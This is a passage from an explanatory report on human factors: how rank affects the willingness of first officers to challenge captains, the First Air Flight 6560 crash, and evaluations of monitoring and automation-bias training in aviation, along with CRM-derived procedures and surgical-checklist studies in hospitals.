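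Her explanation suggests that rank can change what first officers believe as well as what they dare to say. Milanovich and colleagues made a similar argument in 1998, according to Psych Safety's *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*. They attributed first officers' silence to status generalization, in which people defer to those of higher status, rather than to timidity or a lack of skill. If they are right, teaching first officers to speak more firmly addresses only part of the problem.

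### Experiments with a captain who takes risks

Fabre and colleagues' *Hierarchy in the cockpit* (2022) used a captain who followed a script to test how rank influenced student pilots' decisions to continue or abandon a landing. The students were near the end of their training. According to Psych Safety's summary of the experiment, *Hierarchy in the Cockpit*, 17 students judged 50 landing scenarios, first alone and then with a professional Airbus A380 captain. The captain arrived in uniform and almost always chose to land unless the situation was extremely risky.

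The captain's mere presence made the students more willing to take risks. This supports the idea that rank affects judgment, since a student can defer to a captain without any argument. But the students always worked alone first, so practice may have contributed to the change. They also had less experience than most first officers and had only just met the captain.

The experiment measured the problem but did not test a remedy. To test one, researchers would have to give some first officers a fixed threshold and fixed words for challenging the captain, and give others only general encouragement to speak up. The same captain would then have to make the same errors with both groups. Evaluations of whole CRM courses cannot replace such a trial because they do not isolate the effect of the wording.

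Fixed rules probably help, because a limit the airline sets beforehand does not change when the captain is confident. Some calls also bind the crew whoever makes them. An article in The Conversation by one of the experimenters explains that once either pilot calls for a go-around, the crew has to perform it, so a junior pilot does not have to persuade the captain first. Even so, the article notes that first officers call for go-arounds less often than captains do.

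Accidents show that a written rule is not sufficient. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada cites three cases in which the company had some form of two-challenge rule and the first officer did not take over:

- In Yogyakarta, Indonesia, in 2007, a captain repeatedly ignored warnings to go around and overran the runway. Twenty-one people died.
- In Mangalore, India, in 2010, a first officer advised the captain three times to go around. The aircraft overran the runway, and 158 people died. Investigators considered the airline's instructions on the first officer's authority ambiguous.
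- Off Canada in 2011, a helicopter captain, possibly disoriented, let the aircraft descend to 38 feet above the water. No one was hurt.

The investigators chose these cases because the rule had failed, so the cases do not show how often it works. In the two airliner accidents, the first officers did speak up. In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) similarly concluded from cockpit voice recordings that speaking up to those in power is not enough. The captain also has to listen, or the first officer has to be ready to act.

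Dismukes and Berman therefore recommend practice as well as rules. They praise captains who say in the first briefing that they expect to make errors and want the first officer to point them out. This is easy to do and gives the first officer explicit permission to speak up, but Dismukes and Berman did not measure its effect.

### When the colleague trusts the automation

When the automation is wrong, the challenger may have to contradict both a colleague and the displays that colleague is relying on. This can be hard, as it was on First Air Flight 6560, a Boeing 737 approaching Resolute Bay in Arctic Canada in cloud on August 20, 2011. The captain was flying through the autopilot and expected it to follow the localizer, the radio beam that marks the runway's centerline. The autopilot had probably switched to a mode that only held the heading, and neither pilot appears to have noticed.

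The captain had reasons to believe he was right. An error in the compass display made the aircraft appear to be turning back toward the beam, and his flight director probably indicated that he should keep the wings level. The first officer relied on the localizer needle and the GPS, which both showed the aircraft well to the right of its course, where there was a hill.

| Seconds before impact | First officer | Captain |
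|---|---|---|
| 159 to 142 | Said five times that the aircraft was off course | Twice indicated that the autopilot was tracking properly |
| 105 | Asked him to confirm that the needle was at its limit | Agreed, but believed they were on the localizer |
| 95 | Disagreed, and reminded him of the hill | No change of course |
| 82 | Suggested abandoning the approach and solving the problem afterwards | Said he would continue |
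| 70 | Said they were three miles out and not set up to land | Called for more flap |
| 5 | Used his first name and said "I don't like this" | No recorded reply |
| 2 | Said "go around" | Called for go-around thrust about a second later |

Twelve of the 15 people on board died. The first officer had objected for more than two and a half minutes, but most of his statements were about the aircraft's position. The investigators thought he should have stated the consequence and the action needed, such as "We are at risk of hitting the hill; we must go around." The captain took the first officer's remark about not being set up to land as a reminder to hurry.

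The standard words "go around" came too late to know whether they would have persuaded him earlier. An automatic "sink rate" warning had sounded about two seconds before, so either the warning or the words could have prompted his response.

First Air's two-communication rule let the first officer take over if the captain was incapacitated. The captain was answering and moving the controls, so the first officer probably thought the rule did not apply. The investigators believed that stress and workload had subtly incapacitated the captain, but they criticized the rule because it required a busy colleague to diagnose this. A rule based on an uncorrected flight path would have applied well over a minute before the crash.

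With such a rule, pilots can also settle a disagreement about the automation without having to explain it. The pilots spent 80 seconds discussing why the needle and the autopilot seemed to disagree. A needle at its limit requires a go-around whatever the cause, and they could have investigated the compass and the autopilot at a safe height. When two pilots trust different displays, it is usually safer to act as if the more dangerous possibility is true until they know which display is wrong. But after a false fire message, shutting down a healthy engine is itself dangerous, so the challenging pilot should call for a check of a second indication first.

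Taking over is also more complicated, because saying "I have control" does not change the autopilot's mode. The new pilot flying has to disconnect the autopilot or select the right mode, then check that the aircraft responds. An airline could write these steps into the takeover procedure and have crews practice them.

A challenge rule does not help when both pilots accept the same false output, as nearly all the NASA crews did with the fire message. The prompt to question it then has to come from a required second check, an independent alert or someone outside the cockpit.

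### Auditing whether crews trap errors

An airline that wants to know whether its rules work can send observers on normal flights, as Dismukes and Berman did. For each error, observers should record who noticed it, whether that person spoke, what words they used, and whether the aircraft's path or settings changed. They should count corrections made by controllers or by themselves separately from the crew's. They should also ask the pilots afterwards whether they noticed the errors that nobody mentioned. Pilots may misremember or make excuses, but without their answers observers can't distinguish errors the pilots missed from those they noticed but didn't mention.

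Simulators allow a stricter test because the airline knows how many errors were planted. Dismukes and Berman suggest that instructors privately ask one pilot to make a deliberate error and see whether the other catches it. They also suggest programming faults that careful monitoring should reveal. An airline could combine the two by giving a false mode or sensor reading and having the captain accept it. It should then repeat the test with the first officer accepting the same reading, so that it can compare the ranks. It also needs enough trials to estimate the catch rate precisely. If crews catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 72 percent.

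The overall trapping percentage is a poor target. An airline can raise it by telling observers to ignore small deviations, and a more thorough audit will lower it even if crews perform no differently. An airline learns more by tracking a fixed list of serious errors, such as wrong altitudes, wrong modes and unstable approaches, and reporting the results for each separately.

The number of challenges is also hard to interpret, because a fall may mean that pilots are making fewer errors or that they are speaking up less. Callout compliance is easier to measure, and Sumwalt and colleagues suggest that pilots should treat often missing the 1,000-foot callout as a sign that they are monitoring poorly. But Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews failed to make this callout on time in about a third of cases, often making it only after the chime had prompted them. An audit that counts those late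 callouts as correct will record independent checks that did not happen.

Uneventful flights and clean inspections are weak evidence too. Nearly nine in ten deviations had no visible consequence, so a crew can skip checks for years without an incident. First Air pilots had not reported two earlier navigation problems on approach. They also knew when the company was watching and could follow procedures on those days. Airlines can reduce this second problem by keeping audits separate from pilots' formal evaluations, but an observer in the cockpit will always influence the crew somewhat.

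## Training crews to monitor and to check automation

Airlines that find their crews missing automation errors usually respond with training. They can teach general teamwork, explain how the flight modes behave, teach pilots to anticipate what the aircraft should do next, or expose them to automation failures during practice. The evidence for these four kinds of training is hard to compare because researchers have measured different things.

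Mumaw and colleagues, who reviewed the research on training pilots to monitor, sort evaluations into four levels that Kirkpatrick proposed in 1959:

1. Reaction: whether trainees liked the course and thought it useful.
2. Learning: whether they do better on a test of its content.
3. Behavior: whether they work differently afterwards, in a simulator or on the job.
4. Results: whether the organization benefits, for example through fewer safety violations.

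Pilots can enjoy a course, pass its test and make more callouts, and still miss the same automation errors as before.

| What the course teaches | What a session contains | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| General teamwork | Lessons on communication, briefing and decisions, often with a simulated flight and a debriefing | Mostly reaction and learning, sometimes behavior, rarely safety |
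| Flight modes | Exercises in predicting which mode will engage and what the aircraft will do | Little; the trials Mumaw and colleagues found in 2020 were unpublished |
| Anticipation | A method for asking what should happen next and checking whether it does | Learning, and behavior in a simulator |
| Experience of failure | Practice with an aid that sometimes misses a fault or gives a wrong diagnosis | Behavior of individuals in a laboratory |

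### Reviews of CRM courses

In 2001, Salas and colleagues reviewed 57 studies of CRM training. According to Mumaw and colleagues, 15 of the studies evaluated courses meant to improve situation awareness, which is a pilot's grasp of what the aircraft is doing and will do next. Ten of these 15 evaluations measured pilots' performance or effects on the organization, rather than only attitudes or classroom test results. In several of them, courses that taught briefing and planning improved performance.

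Salas and colleagues found mixed results in a second review in 2006. Potter draws on both reviews in *Effects of Online Training on Aircrew Monitoring Behaviors* (2011) and notes that evaluators measured reactions and learning more often than behavior and results, which are harder and slower to measure. O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations in 2008 and found large effects on attitudes and behavior and a medium effect on knowledge. None of the three reviews could show that CRM courses had reduced accidents.

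Accidents are too rare to show whether a course works. Suppose that the relevant kind of accident happens once in a million flights. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect of a course that halves the rate, researchers would need about 45 million flights by crews who had taken the course and as many by crews who had not, and no airline could keep everything else constant for that long.

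Researchers could count automation errors much more easily, but most CRM evaluations have not done so. They grade general skills such as communicating and sharing plans. A crew can improve at these skills and still accept a false engine fire message, because pilots can communicate clearly while both believe it. Pilots also have to notice an error before they can challenge it. Potter cites an older criticism by Sumwalt that CRM courses teach pilots to challenge a colleague but give them little guidance on how to monitor.

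### Advanced CRM

Mumaw and colleagues consider two airline programs the most informative. The first, Advanced CRM, began at a US regional airline. Its developers, Holt, Boehm-Davis and Hansberger, suspected that pilots found general CRM principles hard to apply during flight. They therefore turned the principles into a sequence called Brief-Discuss-Advocate-Resolve and wrote its steps into the airline's operating procedures and cockpit manuals. In one step, the crew agreed on a plan for monitoring, including what each pilot would say.

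One of the airline's fleets received the new procedures and training in how to use them on top of the usual CRM course, while another fleet received only the usual course. After a year, examiners graded pilots from both fleets on simulated flights with unexpected problems and on ordinary flights. Pilots in the Advanced CRM fleet did better on several of the graded items.

Mumaw and colleagues consider this the best evidence that training combined with a change in procedures can improve pilots' awareness across a fleet. They class the outcome as an organizational result, the highest of the four levels. However, the grades measure pilots' behavior rather than accidents or incidents. The study also compared only two fleets, so any other difference between them could have contributed to the result.

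A follow-up at a major airline helps to separate the effects of the training from those of the procedures. It compared pilots who took the usual CRM course, pilots who took the full Advanced CRM program, and pilots who learned the new sequence but kept their old procedures. The full program had some advantage over the usual course. The pilots who learned the sequence without the revised procedures did worst.

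This suggests that the revised procedures accounted for much of the effect. Pilots with revised manuals come to the monitoring plan at a set point in the flight, whereas pilots who have only taken the course must remember to make one during their other tasks. But the first study took four years, partly because the developers had to rewrite so many procedures. An airline that cares mainly about automation could save time by rewriting only a few, such as those for changing the programmed route, leveling off and responding to an engine warning.

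### ESSAI

The European Union funded the second program, Enhanced Safety through Situation Awareness Integration (ESSAI). Hoermann, Banbury and colleagues tested it on 32 British, Italian and German airline pilots in 16 crews. Eight crews took the ESSAI course, and eight had their usual simulator training.

The ESSAI crews first watched a DVD that explained the main concepts with video examples. They then played a simple game in which they had to use the concepts to find their way to a place in the training room. Finally, they flew two simulated flights with demanding situations but no difficult maneuvers, and reviewed a video of each flight with an instructor.

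All crews flew one test flight before the training and another after it. Raters scored each crew from 1 to 3 on about 20 key events per flight, according to whether it noticed the event, understood it and thought ahead. The two groups scored about the same before training, and only the ESSAI crews had improved afterwards.

The comparison with ordinary simulator training is valuable because flying a second test flight should have helped both groups equally. But part of the difference arose because the comparison crews gave worse pre-flight briefings the second time, while the ESSAI crews kept up their standard. Mumaw and colleagues suggest that the course may keep pilots from losing interest as a task becomes familiar. Or the comparison crews, on an ordinary training day, may have been less motivated than the ESSAI crews, who knew they were trying something new.

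The project's reports do not describe the debriefings in detail, so another airline would find it hard to copy what may have been the most useful part. A smaller study by Robinson (2000) suggests that the simulator may not be essential. He gave eight crews one day of classroom training in briefing, planning ahead and managing errors. On a later simulated flight, raters scored their ability to project what would happen next at 96 percent, compared with 76 percent for 35 crews without the course. Few details of the study are available, and the raters may have known which crews had taken the course.

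### Teaching how the automation behaves

Neither program concentrated on flight modes, although gaps in pilots' knowledge of modes contributed to the accidents at San Francisco and Amsterdam. A course that only explains how each mode works may not be enough. Mumaw and colleagues cite a study by Doane, Sohn and Jodlowski in which less experienced pilots predicted events as well as experienced pilots when they needed only general knowledge, but did worse when they had to combine it with the details of a particular situation.

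A session on modes should therefore have pilots practise prediction. The instructor might show them a mode annunciator, an altitude and a clearance, then ask what the aircraft will do in the next minute and which display would show them if it did not. Being able to define HOLD is not enough if a pilot does not expect the airspeed to fall. Mauro and Barshi trained airline pilots to form more accurate expectations about modes, but their study was still unpublished when Mumaw and colleagues wrote in 2020.

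The same knowledge could make crews' conversations more useful than mode callouts alone. Mumaw and colleagues propose a short "check-in" in which the pilot flying states the next target, anything that threatens it, which display to watch and when the pilot monitoring should speak up. In a descent, for example, the pilot flying might say that the autopilot is in a mode that holds speed and should soon return to following the computed path, and ask the pilot monitoring to speak up if it has not done so 15 miles before the next waypoint.

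Some instructors would rather teach pilots to move their eyes as experts do. Bellenkes tried this in 1999 with cues that showed trainees where to look. The trainees did not control the aircraft any better, and they stopped following the expert pattern once the cues disappeared. In a later experiment, people who had never flown learned how the controls affect the aircraft, and they did much better than the more experienced trainees in the earlier experiments. This comparison is weak because the groups were in separate experiments, but it fits the finding that pilots can look straight at a mode label and miss its meaning.

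### A captain who made mistakes on purpose

Mumaw's research group then tried teaching anticipation directly in *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance* (Billman, Mumaw and colleagues, 2021). They tested 19 first officers from a major US airline in a Boeing 737 simulator. Each acted as pilot monitoring on four descents, two before a one-hour lesson and two after. The captain flying the aircraft was secretly working with the researchers.

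The descents contained 15 planted problems. In six of them, the aircraft was in an unsuitable mode, often because the captain had selected the wrong one or failed to arm the right one. In others, a controller gave an instruction that made it hard to meet an altitude limit, or an instrument was misleading. Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, in *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, describe a scripted error in which the captain asked for a flap setting with a limit of 170 knots while the aircraft was still flying at about 190. A first officer who was monitoring the speed would delay moving the flaps and explain why.

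In the lesson, each pilot worked with a trainer through slides that presented monitoring as a repeated cycle of asking the most important question about the flight, finding the evidence, comparing it with what should be happening, and deciding whether to act. The pilots drew the cycle from memory and applied it to the flights they had just made. They also watched a video of another pilot monitoring a similar descent, described what that pilot should have done, and discussed what to tell a colleague.

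The researchers scored each response from 1 (clearly unacceptable) to 4 (ideal). With 3 and 4 counted as successes, the pilots handled 68 percent of the problems over both sessions, but results varied widely by problem. Only five of 16 pilots succeeded when the captain stayed in a vertical navigation mode that no longer suited the descent, and nine of 18 succeeded when he engaged an unsuitable mode for changing altitude. Twelve of 19 handled a false glidepath signal, the problem most like the NASA fire message because neither pilot had caused it.

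After the lesson, the mean score rose from 2.80 to 3.23. Thirteen pilots improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. The improvement was statistically significant, but much larger for the pilots who began with the harder pair of descents.

| Mean score (1 to 4) | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots who flew the harder descents first | 2.51 | 3.19 | +0.68 |
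| Pilots who flew the easier descents first | 3.17 | 3.28 | +0.11 |

A change in the difficulty of the descents could explain why the lesson appears to have helped only one group. That group moved on to easier descents, which inflated its gain, while the second group moved on to harder ones, which hid some of its gain. If the change in difficulty affected both groups equally, averaging their gains cancels out its effect and leaves an improvement of about 0.4 points. This explanation holds only if the second group was better at monitoring from the start, by a similar amount.

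Alternatively, the groups may have been equally good, and the lesson may have helped only on the harder descents. On those, pilots who had taken the lesson averaged 3.28 and those who had not averaged 2.51. On the easier descents, the averages were almost identical (3.19 and 3.17). The four averages fit either explanation, and 19 pilots are too few to decide between them.

The more serious weakness is the lack of a control group. Every pilot had an hour of practice with planted problems before the second session, then flew again with a captain who had already made several mistakes. A sensible first officer would watch him more closely the second time, even without a lesson. Billman and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses. They also acknowledge that they tested the pilots almost immediately, so nobody knows whether the improvement would have lasted until the pilots' next flight.

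The pilots who scored lowest at first improved most. This could mean the lesson helps those who need it, but low scorers also tend to improve most whenever people take an imprecise test twice, because some low first scores are due to bad luck. The pilots were no quicker to deal with the problems they solved.

The eye-tracking data, though exploratory, give some support to teaching pilots questions to ask rather than fixed patterns of looking. In the four problems the researchers examined in detail, successful pilots seemed to shift their attention to whichever display mattered for the problem, while unsuccessful pilots divided their time in much the same way across problems.

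### Learning to anticipate on a laptop

An hour with a trainer and two hours in a simulator are expensive, and airlines like courses that pilots can take at home. In *Initial Measures Show Web-Delivered Learning Module Improves Pilots' Monitoring & Anticipation*, Billman, Corry and colleagues turned the approach into an online tutorial narrated by a pilot. It taught ways to foresee trouble in a descent, such as a series of altitude and speed limits that would be hard for the aircraft to meet. It also taught what the two pilots should tell each other before starting down.

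Thirty-eight US airline pilots, half of them captains, took a test, worked through the tutorial and took another version of the test at least two days later. Their scores on 15 multiple-choice questions rose from 53.9 percent to 80.0 percent. All but one pilot improved.

The gain is large, but it is in learning, the second of Kirkpatrick's levels. Scores rose most, by 33.7 percentage points, on questions about the tutorial's core concepts, which the researchers expected to be new to the pilots. They rose by 21.2 points on managing the aircraft's speed and height, and by 17.1 points on communication. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect pilots learning the tutorial's vocabulary. The study again had no control group, and the pilots may have learned from taking the first test.

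The pilots also wrote a briefing for a descent, which is closer to what they do at work. An early analysis found that, after the tutorial, more of them mentioned an emerging threat at the airport. But pilots writing at home have plenty of time and no radio calls to handle. The researchers say the most important open question is whether the learning carries over to a simulator.

### More callouts, but no better level-offs

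Potter tested monitoring training with 44 US Coast Guard helicopter pilots, who flew a simulator as 22 crews. The pilots in half of the crews had taken a 20-minute online course on monitoring, and the others had spent the same time reading an article on aviation safety. The course recommended a "5-2-1" rule, but nobody told the pilots that they had to use it. Under this rule, the pilot monitoring calls out when the aircraft is 500, 200 and 100 feet from the altitude at which it should level off.

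Two experienced pilots watched recordings of the flights without knowing which crews had taken the course.

| Mean for each group | Course on monitoring | Safety article |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a knowledge test | 92.8% | 47.7% |
| Recommended callouts made | 43.3% | 17.6% |
| Altitude callouts per minute near the target | 1.38 | 0.86 |
| Climbs and descents completed within limits | 92.4% | 89.7% |
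| Distance past the target altitude | 19.3 feet | 17.7 feet |

The course increased the crews' knowledge and callouts, but it made no significant difference on either measure of how well they leveled off. Potter, Blickensderfer and Boquet later published the experiment as a journal article, *Training Monitoring Skills in Helicopter Pilots* (2014). Its abstract reports up to 150 percent more monitoring behaviors but does not mention the level-offs, so someone who reads only the abstract could overestimate what the course achieved.

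The experiment does not rule out a benefit from callouts. Crews without the course already completed about 90 percent of the maneuvers within limits, which left little room to improve. The measured difference was 2.7 percentage points, but with only 11 crews in each group, the true effect of the course could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 points worse to 10 points better. Crews that made more callouts per minute succeeded more often, but this may be because better crews also make more callouts.

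Callouts probably make the most difference when the pilot flying or the autopilot is about to miss the altitude, but this rarely happened. Potter did not test whether the course helps in those cases, which would require making the autopilot fail to level off and seeing who speaks up. Airlines that judge a course by counting callouts may still be misled, because a crew can more than double its callouts with no detectable change in how it flies.

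### Letting people meet the automation's failures

Pilots can read that automation fails and still not expect it to. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, meaning too little checking of automation that has so far seemed reliable. Unless practice includes failures, it may even make complacency worse, because each uneventful hour gives people another reason to trust the system.

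Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* compared two kinds of training in 24 people who supervised a simulated life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something went wrong and diagnosed the fault. During training, some participants experienced faults for which the aid gave no alarm. The others were only told that the aid might fail.

Participants who had experienced the missed alarms later watched the system more carefully for faults and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more than the others did and made just as many commission errors. They seem to have learned that this alarm could fail to sound, but not the more general lesson that the aid could be wrong.

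In another experiment from the same laboratory, trainees who had experienced failures in the aid's advice checked its recommendations more thoroughly than those who had only heard that failures were possible, but some still made commission errors. Looking at the right information is evidently not enough for some people, as Manzey's work on looking without seeing also suggests.

These results complement Skitka's finding that a short lesson on automation bias seemed to reduce students' commission errors but not their omission errors. An airline would do well to combine an explanation of the bias with staged failures. The failures should include both an automated function that stops working without an alert and a false message that prompts the crew to act, because practice with one may not prepare pilots for the other.

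A few failures may be enough to have an effect. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that seeing an aid fail influenced people more than seeing it work. However, an airline pilot may fly for months after a training session without seeing a serious failure, far longer than any of these experiments lasted. An airline would have to retest its pilots to learn how quickly the effect fades.

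All of the participants in these experiments worked alone. Each member of a crew would probably check more after such training, but the crew may gain less than its members do. Suppose that training cuts the share of automation errors each pilot misses from 30 to 20 percent. If the correlation between the two pilots' misses stays at 0.5, the share that both miss falls from 19.5 to 12 percent. But pilots who trained on the same few failures may learn to check the same few things. If the correlation rises to 0.8, both pilots still miss nearly 17 percent of the errors, and the crew loses most of the benefit.

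An airline can reduce this risk by giving different pilots different failures and changing the failures from year to year. It should also train pilots in pairs, because one who checks carefully when alone may leave the checking to a partner. Some of the warnings in training must be genuine, or pilots could learn to doubt every alarm, which would be dangerous when an engine is on fire.

### A sequence for a course

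Mumaw and colleagues recommend building training from short cycles of four steps: concepts, briefing, simulation and debriefing. Their example is an aircraft that is too high on its descent. The same cycle could teach a crew to catch an autopilot that fails to level off.

1. Concepts. Pilots learn how the autopilot captures an altitude, which mode should be armed and which should become active. They also learn how omission and commission errors differ. They can do this at home on a laptop, provided that they have to predict what the aircraft will do and do not just read about it.
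2. Briefing. The crew agrees on the target altitude, the expected mode change, who will watch which display, and at what point the pilot monitoring will speak up. In early sessions, the instructor can point out what matters. In later ones, the crew should have to work it out.
3. Simulation. The crew flies several climbs and descents. The autopilot levels off correctly in most of them, but in one it does not, and no alert sounds. In another flight, the crew receives a false warning that an independent instrument contradicts.
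4. Debriefing. The instructor asks what each pilot expected, what they looked at and when they first had doubts. Then the crew replays the recording to see whether they remember it correctly.

The debriefing should focus on how the crew reached its decision. A crew that caught the error only because it happened to glance at the altimeter at the right moment needs to know it was lucky. Telling pilots only that they missed something does little to help them catch it next time. The recording is especially useful after a false warning, because pilots in the NASA experiments remembered confirming signs that never existed.

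The crew should then repeat the cycle with a different failure that requires the same kind of check, such as a mode that stays armed when it should have become active. Practicing with several examples helps people recognize the principle in a new case.

Not every training cycle needs a full simulator. Kearns (2011) gave private pilots a 90-minute computer course in which some flew practice scenarios with a control yoke and pedals, while others watched videos of the flights and imagined flying. In a later simulator test, the two groups showed about equal awareness, and both did much better than pilots who hadn't taken the course. Neither group became better at managing workload, though, so crews probably still need to practice checking automation while they are busy. They also need to practice together, because imagining a flight doesn't expose them to colleagues who interrupt or disagree.

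Finally, the airline should make the checks it teaches part of its procedures. The Advanced CRM follow-up gives some reason to think that a course without this step could be a waste of money.

### A trial that could show whether it works

To test such a course, an airline could randomly assign crews to three groups. The first would have the usual recurrent training, the second would take the new course, and the third would take the course and use procedures rewritten to match it. All three should spend the same time in the simulator. This would separate the effect of the course from the effects of practice and of the new procedures. The study with the scripted captain could not separate the effect of the course from that of practice.

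The test should use failures that did not appear in the training and an instructor the crews have not met. It should include silent failures, false warnings and genuine warnings. Raters who do not know which group a crew belongs to should record whether either pilot consulted an independent source before acting, whether the crew corrected the problem, and how long this took. They should report the results for false and genuine warnings separately, because otherwise a crew that ignores every warning would seem to have learned to resist false ones.

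The trial would have to be larger than most of the studies so far. If crews caught half of the planted errors after their usual training and 70 percent after the course, the airline would need about 93 crews in each group, with one error per crew, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If each crew faced six errors, and crews differed moderately in ability (a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same crew), about 31 crews in each group would be enough.

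Crews that have just met one failure start looking for the next, so six failures in one afternoon would make every group seem more alert than it is on an ordinary flight. Spreading the failures over several routine training sessions and reporting the results for the first failure separately would be better. At least one session should be six months or a year after the course, when pilots have had time to get used to automation that works.

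## Using the procedures in clinical teams

Hospitals have adopted much of CRM. The main American version is TeamSTEPPS, which the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) developed with the Department of Defense. According to the Society of Hospital Medicine's *Teamwork and Communication* (2025), AHRQ based it on CRM principles. AHRQ PSNet, the agency's patient safety website, describes revisions in 2014 and 2023.

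Most procedures that medicine borrowed compare what one person says with what another heard, did or planned. They can catch a misheard dose or a forgotten antibiotic. But when software misreads a scan, everyone may hear the result correctly and still be wrong about what the scan shows.

### Briefings, checklists, repeat-backs and set phrases

The American Hospital Association's *TeamSTEPPS Pocket Guide* (2024) gives sample wording for most of the procedures. A team starts with a brief to settle who is on the team, what each person will do, what the plan is and what resources are available. If the situation changes, the team holds a huddle to adjust the plan. Afterwards it holds a debrief and asks, among other questions, whether anyone made or avoided an error. The guide's questions for the brief do not mention software, but a team could easily add questions about which AI tools it will use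 and who will check them.

Checklists work by challenge and response, in which one person reads an item aloud and another confirms it. The best-known medical example is the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, which has 19 items and three pauses. Before the anesthetic, the team confirms the patient's identity, the operation and any allergies. Before the incision, everyone gives their name and role, and the team confirms that any antibiotics the patient needs were given in the past hour. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that no sponge or needle is missing.

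Several items concern equipment or images. The team confirms that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is on the patient and working. Before the incision, nurses review whether the other equipment is available, and at the end the team notes any problems with it. The team also confirms that the essential scans on display belong to the right patient. This would catch a mix-up of patients, but the team does not have to ask whether anyone has read the scans correctly.

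A repeat-back checks that a spoken order was heard correctly. In the guide's example, a doctor asks a nurse by name for 1 mg of epinephrine, the nurse repeats the drug, dose and route, and the doctor confirms them. The nurse then gives the drug and says so. AHRQ calls this exchange a check-back. It catches a misheard dose but not a wrong dose that the doctor copied from a computer's recommendation, because the nurse will repeat that dose accurately and the doctor will confirm it. To catch that error, the nurse would have to compare the dose with a separate source, such as the hospital's dosing chart.

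TeamSTEPPS has its own two-challenge rule for speaking up, which ends with an appeal to colleagues or a supervisor instead of a takeover. It also teaches three phrases of increasing strength, known as CUS: "I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable" and "This is a safety issue". The phrases are meant to let anyone "stop the line", as a factory worker might stop an assembly line.

The CUS phrases are easy to remember, but they express the speaker's worry without saying what is wrong. The first officer's "I don't like this" on First Air Flight 6560 had the same weakness. The guide also advises people to state the problem and offer a solution, and the two pieces of advice work better together. A nurse might say, "This is a safety issue. The computer's reading doesn't fit the patient. Please hold the drug until we've looked at the scan."

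### Three studies of surgical deaths

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans, introduced CRM-based training for its surgical teams in 2006. After two months of preparation, each hospital closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anesthesiologists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge each other about safety risks and to hold briefings and debriefings guided by a checklist. The trainers coached each hospital by telephone four times over the following year.

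In *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, Neily, Mills and colleagues compared 74 hospitals that had received the training with 34 that had not. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18 percent at the trained hospitals and by 7 percent at the others. Each additional quarter in the program was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations.

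The VHA scheduled training by asking its regional directors which dates they preferred, based on how ready their hospitals were, so the order was not random. The trained hospitals also started with more deaths, and hospitals that have had an unusually bad year tend to improve even without training. Neily and colleagues therefore matched hospitals with similar starting death rates, and the decline was still about 50 percent greater in the trained hospitals.

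The evidence is weaker without matching. Dividing the two death-rate ratios (0.82 / 0.93) gives 0.88, meaning the ratio was 12 percent lower with training. The 95 percent interval runs from about 25 percent lower to 4 percent higher. Young-Xu, Neily and Mills (2011), in *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity*, found that complications improved too, but they used data from the same study, so their result is not independent confirmation.

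*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the World Health Organization's checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Local investigators introduced it over one week to one month, using lectures, written materials or direct guidance. The share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent, and deaths fell by almost half.

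These results led hospitals around the world to adopt checklists. The Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared a three-month period before each hospital introduced its checklist with one after. They found no significant change in deaths, and the complication rate went only from 3.86 to 3.82 percent.

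| Study | What the hospitals introduced | Operations or patients | Deaths per 1,000, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neily and colleagues, 74 trained hospitals | Team training, briefings and a year of coaching | 182,409 with the row below | 17 and 14 |
| Neily and colleagues, 34 untrained hospitals | Nothing yet | See above | 15 and 14 |
| Haynes and colleagues, 8 hospitals | Checklist, with local instruction | 7,688 | 15 and 8 |
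| Urbach and colleagues, 101 hospitals | Checklist, with public reporting | 215,711 | 7.1 and 6.5 |

### Why the results differ

The VHA and Ontario results are closer than they first appear. In Ontario the odds of death fell by 9 percent, about as much as deaths fell at the untrained VHA hospitals, as would be expected if a checklist without team training did very little. But the confidence interval for Ontario runs from a 20 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase, so it also includes the 12 percent difference between the trained and untrained VHA hospitals. The drop that Haynes and colleagues found is well outside that interval.

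Some hospitals in that trial had more room to improve than others. At one, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 percent, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent. A hospital that already gives antibiotics on time cannot improve in this way. But complications also fell, from 11.6 to 7.0 percent, at a hospital where teams carried out all six of the safety steps the researchers tracked for 94 percent of patients both before and after. Better teamwork might explain that, but so might chance, or the extra care people take when they know they are being studied.

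Ontario's hospitals may also have used their checklists less thoroughly than they reported. They reported using them in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010. Leape, a Harvard patient safety researcher, doubted such figures in an editorial, which The Hospitalist covered in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39 percent of operations. Patients there had much lower odds of death when the checklist was complete, but this may be partly because teams skip items in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die.

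Nearly all the Ontario hospitals gave staff some kind of instruction, but the province did not require team training. Urbach and colleagues note that, apart from the eight-hospital trial, the studies that found large benefits either combined a checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer checklist. Airlines similarly found with Advanced CRM that training combined with revised procedures worked better than training alone. Nobody had randomly assigned hospitals to use a surgical checklist when Urbach and colleagues wrote, so the case for combining checklists with team training rests on comparisons between hospitals that may have differed in other ways.

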